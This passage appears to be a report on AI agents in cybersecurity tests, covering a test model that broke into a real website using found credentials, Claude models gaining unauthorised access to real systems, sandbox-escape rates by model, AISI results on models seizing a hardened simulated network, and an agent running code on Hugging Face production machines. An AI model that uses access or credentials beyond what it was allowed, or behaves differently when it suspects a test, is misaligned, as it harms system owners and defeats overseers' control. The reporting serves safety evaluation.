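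A network configuration mistake caused the incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Irregular had told the agents that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. The model exploited a basic flaw and also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account.

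Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, and these models had also been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

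If Irregular had based a network model on its own plans, the model would have contained the same mistake as its instructions to the agents. A program that read the actual network settings, as NetSPA does with firewall rules, would have been more likely to find the connection. But even a correct model wouldn't have shown that an agent might mistake a stranger's website for its target.

### Later tests of behaviour and reach

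Two results from late 2026 help to separate what agents will do from what they can do. The first comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which has stronger safeguards and is open to all users. Anthropic put several models in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives these rates:

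| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5, which has by far the highest rate, also produced most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. The fall to about 3% is a large improvement, but a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks would still expect about 31 cases. The rate may also differ outside the test. Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

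AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network has strong security controls and, unlike an earlier and easier one, no route planted by AISI for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the result applies to an attacker who already has that access. Here again, a network differed from what its designers thought it was, even though they had built it themselves. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

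GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same network. Yet in July, an agent using that model had run code on one of Hugging Face's production machines by repeating an attack that another agent had developed. A model's failure on a simulated network is therefore weak evidence of what it could reach in a company where it can find credentials and methods that work, left by other agents.
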